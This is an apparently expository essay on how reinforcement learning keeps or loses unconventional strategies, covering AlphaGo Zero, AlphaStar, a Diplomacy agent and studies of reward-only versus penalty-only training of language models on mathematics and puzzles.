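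### Go without human examples

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started from random play and learned Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. The imitator correctly predicted 54.3 percent of moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0 percent for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the imitator within the first 24 hours of training.

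A larger version, trained for 40 days without seeing any human games, rated the professional's move as the most likely one 51.3 percent of the time. By this measure, longer training did not make its play stranger, although the larger network may have contributed to this result.

AlphaGo Zero also beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. That score overstates the benefit of doing without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In separate tests, two changes to the network's design each added around 600 Elo points, and a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it used the same network design and learning algorithm, but it began by imitating human games and relied on some handwritten features. AlphaGo Zero won that match by 89 games to 11, but even this result doesn't isolate the effect of human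 examples, because the handwritten features also differed.

AlphaGo Zero's training penalizes failure less directly than the language-model training described earlier, which makes every step of a failed answer less likely, including any good ones. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to match how often the search explored each move and, separately, to predict who won. Losing a game lowers the network's estimate of the chance of winning from the positions in it, but a move becomes less likely only if later searches explore it less.

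During self-play, the search ran only 1,600 simulations per move, too few to reach the strange move in the example above. Silver and colleagues therefore mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, giving the noise a quarter of the weight, so that any move might be tried. They also allowed every legal move, whereas all earlier programs had forbidden a player to fill in its own "eyes", the enclosed points that keep a group of stones alive.

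The strategies that AlphaGo Zero dropped during training were conventional ones. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals commonly play, but later played previously unknown variations more often. After 47 hours, for example, it most often played a sequence common among professionals, and it then switched to a new version. Top players now study these variations. AlphaGo Zero may have dropped the older sequences because they were worse, or because it stopped practising them once another seemed slightly better.

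### StarCraft and the strategies that need practice

Human examples mattered far more in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and an army at the same time. An agent has around 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it gets feedback on whether it won.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain how a good strategy can look bad in such a game. If an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units builds aircraft, it will use them clumsily at first and lose more often. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the long sequence of actions needed to build aircraft and use them well. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a vicious circle in which the agent abandons strategies that take longer to improve, which makes them seem less and less effective.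 Although the win condition is exact, the agent judges each strategy by how well it can currently carry it out.

AlphaStar, the agent that DeepMind built for the game, used recordings of human games to break this circle. It began by imitating them. During reinforcement learning, it then paid a KL penalty for diverging from the imitation policy. In some games it also received a summary of one human player's strategy, such as the order in which that player put up buildings, and earned extra reward for following it. Vinyals and colleagues tested these measures by adding them one at a time:

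| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| **Reinforcement learning without human data** | 149 |
| **Imitation only** | 936 |
| **Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation** | 1,020 |
| **The same, with the KL penalty** | 1,400 |
| **The same, with rewards for following human strategies as well** | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" opponent scores 418. The tests used one map, one pairing of the game's three races and relatively short training runs.

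Reinforcement learning improved AlphaStar by only 84 points over imitation alone when the agent was free to drift away from human play, and by 464 when a penalty discouraged it from doing so. Penalizing unconventional play thus made the agent much stronger. Go probably differs because a Go program can test an unfamiliar move by searching ahead, with a few hundred options at most, whereas AlphaStar acts directly from its network.

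These ratings measure strength, not the number of strategies that survived. The developers explain the gain by saying that human data preserved a variety of strategies. This is plausible, since the last measure in the table rewards the agent for practising many different human openings.

AlphaStar's training opponents also preserved a variety of strategies. DeepMind trained it in a league that included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league, and periodically reset these exploiters to encourage diversity. Agents that mainly played against themselves also reached high ratings, but they more often forgot how to beat their own earlier versions.

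The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of human players, compared with 84 percent for the version trained only by imitation. The improvement went beyond better imitation. The professional player Diego Schwimer called its play "unimaginably unusual" and said it made him question how much of the game professionals had really explored. *SCC*, a paper on a later StarCraft agent that also learned from human games first, reports strategies that do not appear in human play.

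### A Diplomacy agent held close to human play

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and can hardly win without cooperating. An agent that learns only by playing copies of itself may settle on ways of cooperating that no human uses. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by training an agent, Diplodocus, with a KL penalty for departing from a policy that imitates people.

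The penalty's weight, λ, does the same job as β in the previous section. By the same formula, a move that people make 10,000 times less often than the usual one needs an extra λ · log(10,000) in expected score to become equally likely. Scores range from 0 to 1, so the requirement varies enormously:

| λ | Extra score that the strange move needs |
|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.92 |
| **0.01** | 0.09 |
| **0.0001** | 0.0009 |

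During training, Bakhtin and colleagues mixed tightly and loosely constrained players so that the agent learned to expect human-like opponents. Diplodocus-Low used λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High used 0.01 and 0.1. In real games, both versions chose their own moves with a λ of 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it was 0.01. The agent therefore expected the other players to be conventional but was almost free to play unconventionally itself. It still considered only about 30 candidate actions per turn, which its trained network proposed.

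The researchers then compared it with earlier types of agent, which they retrained with the same network design. Each agent played 1,000 games among a varied group of mostly human-like programs. An even share of the score would be 14.3 percent.

| Agent | Use of human games in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-Low** | Penalty for departing from human play, sometimes very weak | 29% |
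| **Diplodocus-High** | Penalty for departing from human play | 28% |
| **DNVI** | Starts from imitation, no penalty | 15% |
| **DORA** | None | 13% |

As in StarCraft, starting from human examples helped little unless something kept the agent's play close to them. Both agents without a penalty drifted further from human play as training went on. DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but DORA did poorly among players who did not share its conventions. The agents also used different search methods, but Diplodocus-High kept a clear lead over DORA and DNVI when Bakhtin and colleagues gave them all the same search during play.

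Diplodocus also did well against people. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, the High version ranked first and the Low version third among the 43 players with at least five games, while DORA came 32nd. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans.

Three expert players also judged the agents from anonymised games. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, but they disagreed about Diplodocus-Low. One called it "exceptional", and another said it made moves that no one would expect from a human but that were stronger than a human's. The third rated it "very weak" because it seemed to abandon its own position for "questionable adventures". Each expert saw a different set of seven games per agent, so the third may have seen some of Diplodocus-Low's worst games. Even so, training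 on that expert's verdicts would have penalised an agent that finished third.

Markus Zijlstra, the expert who described Diplodocus's naval opening for Germany, gives Dharna and colleagues more examples. Playing England, Diplodocus once abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra also explains that the German opening left the border with France weak, but most French players did not attack because they saw no threat in a Germany that had built fleets. The opening therefore worked partly because it was unfamiliar, and it might fare worse against players who had studied it.

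### People learning from the agents

Zijlstra adopted a milder form of the agent's approach. When under attack, he now pushes for areas that are easy to defend, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, instead of putting his home territory first. He says this helped him match Diplodocus's results for much of one tournament.

Researchers have studied this kind of learning more systematically in chess. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned the game from its rules alone. Hassabis writes that it found interesting new strategies, although people had already analysed chess heavily with computers. Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network and selected those that seemed new to human chess and teachable. They tested four grandmasters on positions that illustrated these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's choices, and tested them again on new positions. All four improved.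 The sample was small and practice could account for some of the gain, but the result suggests that people can learn and use the patterns behind at least some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar moves.

### What an exact win condition protects

Every agent in these experiments was trained to achieve a result that a program could calculate. If a strange move helped to win a game, the grader recorded a win, regardless of what an expert would have thought of it. This makes games a favourable setting for unconventional strategies. The experiments are weak evidence about tasks such as writing an essay or advising a patient, where the grader may mistake a good but unfamiliar attempt for a failure.

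An exact score can also fail to measure what a player wants. One of the experts who reviewed Diplodocus-Low thought it took too many risks for tournament play. The agent maximised its average score per game, while a tournament player may prefer steadier results.

Even in Go, a shortcut reintroduced some grading errors. To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that looked clearly lost, and some of those games could still have been won. Silver and colleagues measured how often this happened by disabling resignation in a tenth of the self-play games and playing them to the end. They set the threshold for resigning so that mistaken resignations stayed below 5 percent. The check was easy because playing a Go game to the end shows who wins.

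## Experiments that separate rewarding successes from penalising failures

Mathematics problems with checkable answers can be graded almost as exactly as games of Go. Researchers have used them for a test that the game experiments did not include. They train one copy of a language model only on its successes and another only on its failures, then compare the two. If penalties are what remove unconventional strategies, the copy trained on failures should lose more of them.

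*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that some researchers had wanted to discard failed attempts altogether, while others had argued that making bad answers less likely helps a model settle on good ones faster.

### Training on half of the feedback

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available mathematics model, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The model attempted each problem eight times. Reward-only training used the correct answers and made them more likely. Penalty-only training used the wrong answers and made them less likely. For comparison, the researchers also ran Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the standard algorithm, which uses both.

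They then sampled 256 answers to each test problem and calculated pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, for k from 1 to 256. The table gives results for the MATH test problems and for AIME 2025, a harder competition. The mixed method applies full penalties but scales rewards down to a tenth.

| | MATH, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
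| **Base model** | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 17.9 | 46.7 |
| **Reward only** | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 43.3 |
| **Penalty only** | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 24.1 | 53.3 |
| **GRPO** | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| **Mixed method** | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 56.7 |

Penalty-only training raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, although the model never received a reward for a correct answer. The model matched or beat the base model at every k on both of these test sets and on AMC23. Reward-only training raised pass@1 by a similar amount, but the resulting model gained much less from extra attempts. Zhu and colleagues say that it fell below the base model beyond k = 8, though on MATH this happened by k = 4. After 256 attempts, the reward-only model had failed to solve 8.8 percent of the MATH problems, compared with 3.1 percent for both the base model and the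 penalty-only model.

The MATH result is more reliable than the AIME 2025 result. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the penalty-only model's lead over the base model at k = 256 amounts to two problems. Pass@k also counts solved problems rather than methods, so a model could lose several valid methods for a problem without its score changing. But when a model stops solving a problem it used to solve, it has lost every method that worked on it, at least within 256 attempts.

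Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it concentrates it on a few. In these experiments, entropy stayed close to the base model's level under penalty-only training and dropped quickly under reward-only training, with GRPO in between.

The second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer in a thinking mode, where it first reasons at length, or in a non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the non-thinking mode to see whether training would bring out an ability the model was known to have. In thinking mode, the untrained model scored 94.5 on MATH at k = 1 and 97.8 at k = 64. Penalty-only training brought the non-thinking mode to 94.0 and 98.0, and GRPO brought it to 93.9 and 98.2. Reward-only training did not improve the model and made it significantly worse on MATH and AMC23. Apparently, penalties led the model to use better reasoning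 that it had seldom used in this mode, while rewards reinforced what it was already doing.

However, Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when penalty-only training continued for hundreds of updates. The mixed method did not show this decline.

### What a single update does

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose that at some point in a problem the model has three options. It has a 40 percent chance of choosing an ordinary method that works, a 10 percent chance of choosing an unusual method that also works, and a 50 percent chance of making a mistake.

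Zhu and colleagues worked out how each score changes. If p is an option's current probability, rewarding that option raises its score by (1 − p) times the step size and lowers every other option's score by that other option's own probability times the step size. Penalising an option reverses all the signs. (Their formulas include a further factor that is the same for all the options, which the training program cancels out.)

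With a step size of 0.5, rewarding the ordinary method changes the three scores by +0.30, −0.05 and −0.25. Penalising the mistake changes them by +0.20, +0.05 and −0.25. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by e raised to the power of its score change, then rescaled so that the three add up to 1.

| | Ordinary method | Unusual method | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the update** | 40% | 10% | 50% |
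| **After rewarding the ordinary method** | 52.7% | 9.3% | 38.0% |
| **After penalising the mistake** | 49.7% | 10.7% | 39.6% |
| **After rewarding the unusual method** | 37.5% | 17.9% | 44.6% |

Rewarding one good option takes probability away from the other good option as well as from the mistake. Penalising the mistake makes both good options more likely, but each option's score rises in proportion to its existing probability. The ordinary method therefore becomes 24 percent more common and the unusual one only 7 percent more common, while an option that starts near zero gains almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues accordingly describe penalties as refining a model's existing knowledge rather than introducing entirely new behaviours.

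In the last row, a single reward for the unusual method nearly doubles its probability, which penalties can't do. When the model has only just discovered a strategy, rewarding it for working raises its probability far more than penalising the alternatives does.

### The same goal, reached through different samples

Rewarding successes and penalising failures have the same goal, despite their very different results. The probabilities of a correct answer and a wrong answer add up to 1, so raising the first is the same as lowering the second. If every update averaged over unlimited fresh attempts, the two kinds of training would make essentially the same changes.

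In the example, the unusual method's score rises by an average of 0.025 per attempt under both penalty-only and reward-only training. Under penalty-only training, the score rises by 0.05 after each mistake, and half of all attempts are mistakes. Under reward-only training, it falls by 0.05 in the 40 percent of attempts that use the ordinary method and rises by 0.45 in the 10 percent that use the unusual one. The gain under reward-only training therefore depends on the rare attempts that use the unusual method. About 43 percent of groups of eight contain no such attempt, and in those groups reward-only training can lower the method's score but not raise it.

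The contrast is sharper once the model has stopped making mistakes, because penalty-only training then makes no further changes, while reward-only training keeps rewarding whichever correct answers come up. Under reward-only training, neither of two working strategies gains on average, but chance differences build up until one dominates, as in the urn-like simulations described earlier. GRPO avoids this on problems where all eight answers are correct, because it doesn't update the model on them.

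Rewarding successes thus narrows a model largely through sampling noise. Larger groups of attempts should reduce the difference between rewarding successes and penalising failures, though Zhu and colleagues used groups of eight throughout.

### Tasks on which the model rarely succeeds

Qwen models are unusually good at mathematics before any reinforcement learning. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether penalties work as well in other settings. They trained a general Qwen model and a Llama model on mathematics and on SynLogic, a set of synthetic logic puzzles that neither model could solve at first. Their standard training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The mathematics test was MATH500.

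| | Qwen2.5-7B: MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B: SynLogic | Llama-3.1-8B: MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B: SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| **Rewards and penalties** | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| **Reward only** | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| **Penalty only** | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |

Penalties alone produced no improvement on the puzzles. A model that fails nearly every time can learn from penalties to avoid its current answers, but there are thousands of other wrong answers it can switch to. Rewarding even one lucky success moves it towards answers that work. Entropy also stayed higher under penalty-only training, so the model kept giving varied answers but found no good ones.

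Wu and colleagues conclude that penalty-only training works only when a model is already strong at the task, but their figures suggest that a weaker model can benefit too. They class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet penalties alone helped it there about as much as rewards alone. A model that solves a third of the problems may already have enough good alternatives for penalties to promote.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the split on three models and concluded that either half alone harms reasoning. The damage varied considerably:

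- Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models that Zhu and colleagues used, improved under either half but improved more under both. Penalty-only training matched standard training at pass@32 without beating it.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from another model's long solutions, got worse under either half and improved steadily only with both.
- Qwen3-8B-Base learned under rewards alone to guess answers without working them out. Under penalties alone, it made no steady progress and ended up producing garbled text.

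Tang and colleagues attribute the garbling to penalties that keep moving probability away from likely tokens, until irrelevant ones start to appear. They also found that penalty-only training scored highest on discovery, which they measured as the share of short word sequences in a model's answers that had never appeared in earlier ones. But garbled text also contains many new sequences, so a high score could reflect either new reasoning or nonsense.

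Later experiments gave more support to weighting penalties above rewards than to using penalties alone. When Tang and colleagues varied the balance on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model did best on held-out problems when rewards had half the weight of penalties. They also tested Zhu and colleagues' mixed method on three models, and its average accuracy over five benchmarks was two to three points higher than GRPO's on all three.

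### When penalties feed the dominant option

The mistake was common in the three-option example, but the same formula has a different effect when the mistake is rare. Suppose the model now uses the ordinary method 85 percent of the time, still uses the unusual method 10 percent of the time, and makes the mistake 5 percent of the time. The step size is still 0.5.

| | Ordinary method | Unusual method | Mistake |
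|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the update** | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| **After penalising the mistake** | 90.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |

The unusual method loses 2.7 percentage points, almost as much as the mistake, even though no grader rejected it. The penalty raises the ordinary method's score by 0.425 but the unusual method's by only 0.05. When the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, part of the ordinary method's gain comes from the unusual method's share.

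For small updates, the formula implies that an unpenalised option gains probability only if its probability plus the penalised option's probability is greater than the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. That sum is the chance that two separate attempts choose the same option. The unusual method therefore gains in the earlier example, where 0.60 exceeds 0.42, but loses here, where 0.15 is far below 0.735.

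Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple model that penalising one option always raises the probability of the most likely remaining option. The other options tend to become less likely, especially if the model is already confident and the penalised option was unlikely to begin with. They were trying to explain why direct preference optimization, which trains a model on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, made even the preferred answers less likely if it ran for too long. The rejected answers often came from other models or from people, so the model being trained would seldom have written them itself. Penalising them therefore shifted probability to whatever the model was already most likely to write.

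Reinforcement learning penalises the model's own attempts, which contain common mistakes more often than rare ones. This should weaken squeezing, at least early on. As training makes the model more confident, a larger share of its remaining mistakes will be rare.

Tang and colleagues have the most direct evidence that squeezing occurs in reinforcement learning. Entropy fell when they strengthened the penalties on the least probable tokens in wrong answers, and rose when they did the same for the most probable tokens. They used this result to design a method that, early in training, gives extra weight to improbable tokens in correct answers and probable tokens in wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 40.4 percent accuracy with this method and 36.3 percent with standard training.

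In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that squeezing is what limits exploration in reinforcement learning. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and measured pass@128 on five sets of competition problems. With 3,000 training questions, GRPO lowered the average from 40.0 to 36.7 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but raised it from 34.7 to 48.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model. They suggest that the smaller model began with a more concentrated distribution, which would make squeezing worse.

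Their remedy alternates reinforcement learning with short periods in which the model imitates a selection of its own attempts, which favours improbable attempts and includes wrong ones. It gave a higher average pass@128 than GRPO in five of six comparisons. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because they never trained on penalties alone. The narrowing they corrected could equally have come from rewards, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

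All these calculations describe a single update. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) cautions that the effect may not last a whole training run, since rewards also act on the model and may change where the probability goes. Developers also often reuse a batch of attempts for several updates and ignore any token whose probability has already changed too much in relative terms. According to *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), rare tokens reach that limit most often, so common tokens dominate the later updates. This would weaken both penalties for rare mistakes and rewards for rare successes.

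### Good steps in failed answers

A failed attempt may contain a good idea. Suppose the delivery robot takes the public footpath, saves five minutes and then drops the parcel on the doorstep. If the grader marks the whole trip as a failure, training makes both taking the footpath and dropping the parcel less likely.

Penalising a failure lowers the scores of routine steps much less than those of unusual ones. The penalty lowers a token's score by the step size times (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. The score of a token at 99 percent therefore barely changes, while the score of the opening step of an unusual method, at 2 percent, falls 98 times as much.

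In standard training, successes can offset these penalties. Suppose two of eight answers in a group are correct, and the unusual opening appears in one correct answer and one wrong one. GRPO's weights give the opening +1.73 and −0.58, a net gain. Penalty-only training gives it 0 and −1, and the mixed method gives it +0.1 and −1. The opening would recover some of this loss in other groups, because penalties on other mistakes slightly raise its score. But this recovery is slow, and it happens only if answers that use the opening fail less often than the model's answers in general.

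To find which steps matter, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, split the feedback into four groups, by whether the answer was right or wrong and whether the model was confident or uncertain at that token. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one group at a time. Penalties at uncertain points worked about 1.5 times as fast as penalties at confident points and led to higher accuracy. Rewards at confident points caused entropy to collapse and eventually left the model worse than the base model at pass@256. Uncertain points are often where an answer could branch towards different methods. Penalties therefore help most at the same points where they could suppress an unusual method after one poor attempt.

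Penalties can also spread to correct answers that resemble the wrong ones, because a language model uses the same network for both. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that training sometimes leaves correct answers hardly more likely than before, or even less likely, and calls this lazy likelihood displacement. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives two conditions that make it worse: wrong answers that were improbable, as with squeezing, and wrong answers that closely resemble correct ones.

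Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ResRL* that giving penalties more weight, as the mixed method does, makes this problem worse. Their alternative compares the network's internal representation of each token in a wrong answer with its representations of tokens in correct answers to the same question. It penalises the token less when the match is closer. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

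| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GRPO** | 35.9 | 53.1 | 56.2 |
| **Mixed method of Zhu and colleagues** | 47.5 | 52.1 | 61.9 |
| **ResRL** | 48.6 | 57.0 | 64.7 |

Not penalising the shared steps probably accounts for some of ResRL's advantage, but Lin and colleagues also adjusted the reward for answer length, so the totals don't show how much. The mixed method still beat GRPO by a wide margin on two of the three models, which suggests that collateral penalties are usually a smaller problem than the narrowing caused by rewards.

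ResRL can protect a good step only if a similar step appears in a correct answer to the same question. If an unusual method has always failed so far, perhaps because the model carries it out badly, no correct answer resembles it, and it is likely to receive close to the full penalty.

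## Experiments that count solutions before and after training

Developers usually train a model on its successes and failures together. To find out whether the model loses working methods as a result, researchers can ask it the same question hundreds or thousands of times, before and after training, and compare the answers. A method that has only become rarer should still appear eventually.

Researchers who have counted solutions before and after training disagree about what verifiable-reward training does. Some think it only sharpens a model, making it more likely to give correct answers it could already give, while others think it can also teach new methods. If it only sharpens, training can keep or lose the base model's unconventional strategies but can't add new ones.

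### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

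A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a test has two problems and a base model solves each in 5 percent of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5 percent and its pass@128 is almost 100 percent. If training raises the success rate to 90 percent on one problem but cuts it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45 percent and pass@128 falls to 50 percent.

In one of the training runs by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell steadily. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped slightly. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although such a penalty might be expected to protect rare methods.

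With so many attempts, a model might reach some correct answers by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 problems checked, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so luck evidently doesn't explain most of the base model's successes.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what a trained model can do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The base model's default answer was wrong on 29 school mathematics problems that the trained model got right, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This was an easy test, because the base model solved these problems in about a quarter of its attempts.

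Training a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a much stronger model's solutions did raise the limit, and the trained model beat the base model at every number of attempts. This shows that a small model can learn new methods from a stronger one, but not that it can discover them on its own.

### Problems the starting model never solved

ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time. The team penalized KL divergence from a reference policy but periodically reset that policy, so the model could keep moving away from its starting point. They reported gains even on tasks the starting model never solved.

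In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), a team that included four of ProRL's authors, retested ProRL's models. They gave the starting model and the trained model at least a thousand attempts at each question, and several thousand at each mathematics question. The table shows how the second version of ProRL did on 3,404 questions.

| | Starting model solved it | Starting model never solved it |
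|---|---|---|
| **ProRL solved it** | 2,388 | 48 |
| **ProRL never solved it** | 175 | 793 |

Luck accounts for some of these changes, because a model may happen to solve a very hard question once in several thousand attempts or not at all. But if the two models were equally capable, luck would produce about as many gains as losses, and ProRL lost more than three questions for each one it gained.

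The results varied between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96 percent of the questions in one attempt and the starting model 12 percent, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28 percent in one attempt and the starting model 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent. On a one-dimensional pattern puzzle, a planning task and a harder version of graph colouring, ProRL's first version kept its lead however many attempts the researchers allowed. Training had apparently enabled the model to find some solutions that the starting model could hardly ever produce.

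*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer case of a model learning something new. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game where players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

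Standard training made no progress on these puzzles because every attempt earned a reward of 0. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases that its program passed. The model could learn from this reward, but progress soon stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. When the researchers went back to rewarding only programs that passed every test, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more updates. It then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved nearly every puzzle.

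The partial credit was a form of reward shaping, and it could have trained the model to stop at nearly correct programs. Using it only at the start of training avoided this problem. On a harder family of puzzles, though, the model still solved none with the same method.

In another DELTA experiment, which bears more directly on unconventional strategies, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model then solved 60 to 70 percent of new problems that combined skills it had practised separately. It still solved almost none that needed a different kind of solution, such as those with special starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path forever. Training had not suppressed these solutions, but general practice had not led the model to them either.

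Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that the two sides may have observed different stages of the same process. In their analysis, training first raises the probability of a good answer that the model often samples, while the probability of a better but rarer answer hardly changes. Once the common answer is close to its maximum probability, further rewards barely affect it. If the model then samples the better answer, that answer scores above average and becomes more likely, while the common one becomes less likely.

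This second stage happens only if the rare answer earns more than the common one. If both are correct, both earn 1, and longer training does not help the rare answer in this way. The analysis therefore offers some hope for an unconventional method that works where the usual method fails, but not for one that works only where the usual method also works.

Outside help is a more direct way to expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes training that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. As with imitation, the new ways of solving problems came at least partly from the teacher.

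### What pass@k leaves out

All of these comparisons use pass@k, which misses the loss of a method if the model can still solve the problem another way. Counting the different solutions in a fixed number of attempts seems an obvious improvement, but that number also depends on accuracy. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, propose looking only at the correct answers and asking how likely two of them are to differ:

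D = 1 − Σ q²

Here q is one solution's share of the correct answers, and the sum runs over all the solutions.

Suppose a problem has four solutions. Before training, a model is right 10 percent of the time, and its correct answers use all four equally often. After training, it is right 90 percent of the time, but 97 percent of its correct answers use the same solution, and each of the other three accounts for 1 percent.

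| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of solving the problem in 8 attempts** | 57% | Almost 100% |
| **Average number of different solutions in 8 attempts** | 0.73 | 1.21 |
| **Chance that two correct answers differ (D)** | 75% | 6% |

The trained model produces more distinct solutions in eight attempts because it makes so few mistakes. Only the last measure shows that it has almost stopped using three of the four solutions.

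d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench, in which a program identifies each solution as well as checking it. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on five kinds of task, using three reinforcement-learning algorithms. D fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. In the worst case, on Python programming tasks, the number of test problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to 22 out of 128. A form of replay that practises each stored solution equally often, much like the replay of lost solutions in earlier simulations, improved both accuracy and variety.

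These figures depend on what counts as a different solution. In some ModeBench tasks, different solutions are different routes to the same answer. In others, such as colouring a graph, they are different valid answers, which a model might reach by the same method. A fall in D is therefore only sometimes evidence that a model has lost a strategy.

### Listing every solution to a Countdown puzzle

Most mathematics problems have no complete list of solutions, so nobody can say what share of them a model has found. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoided this difficulty by using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The player must use each number exactly once and may add, subtract, multiply or divide. A program can list every valid solution. If the numbers are 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target is 24, there are four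 solutions, apart from rearrangements:

- 4 × 7 + 5 − 9
- 4 × 9 − 5 − 7
- 7 × (9 − 5) − 4
- 5 × (7 − 4) + 9

A model that always gave the first of these would have perfect accuracy and perfect pass@k but would find only a quarter of the solutions.

Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). At several points in training, they sampled 320 answers to each of 150 puzzles that the model had not trained on. Solution coverage is the share of a puzzle's valid solutions that appeared in its 320 answers, averaged over the puzzles.

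| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| **25** | 0.5% | 41.6% | 18.9% |
| **50** | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| **75** | 12.9% | 54.3% | 28.3% |
| **150** | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| **275** | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

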